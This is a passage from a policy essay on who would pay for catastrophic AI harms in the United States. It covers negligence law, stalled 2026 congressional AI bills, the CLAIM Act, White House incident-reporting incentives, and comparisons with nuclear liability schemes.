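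Courts could fill some of these gaps. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise decide that an AI developer should have taken a cheap precaution that its competitors also neglected. But developers would learn what the law required only after someone was harmed and sued.

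Congress has considered clearer rules without passing them. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to require developers to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and whether to let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Eleven AI bills, including one requiring outside audits, had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

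On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A clearer right to sue would help victims when the company can pay, but it would not provide money for damages beyond the company's means.

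The administration has also moved towards giving AI companies limited protection. On October 9 its AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. By November it was urging agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that reported critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. The policy as described concerns regulators, so it would not stop victims from suing. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader bargain, in which companies receive immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure.

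Bessent's refusal avoids an implicit subsidy but does not settle who would pay after a catastrophe. It leaves the United States close to Japan's position before Fukushima, with no cap on what a company can owe and no guarantee that it can pay. Japan at least required each nuclear operator to have ¥120 billion available. American AI developers have no comparable federal requirement, so the government would have to decide after the damage was done whether to help.

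Congress may be unlikely to create an AI backstop before a large loss. It passed its terrorism and airline schemes only after September 11, and it lost interest in pandemic insurance once it had paid for emergency relief. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act before any serious accident at a commercial reactor, but utilities and their suppliers were refusing to build reactors without it. AI developers are spending heavily without a backstop, so Congress is under much less pressure to offer one and has not used the prospect of one to demand inspections or premiums.
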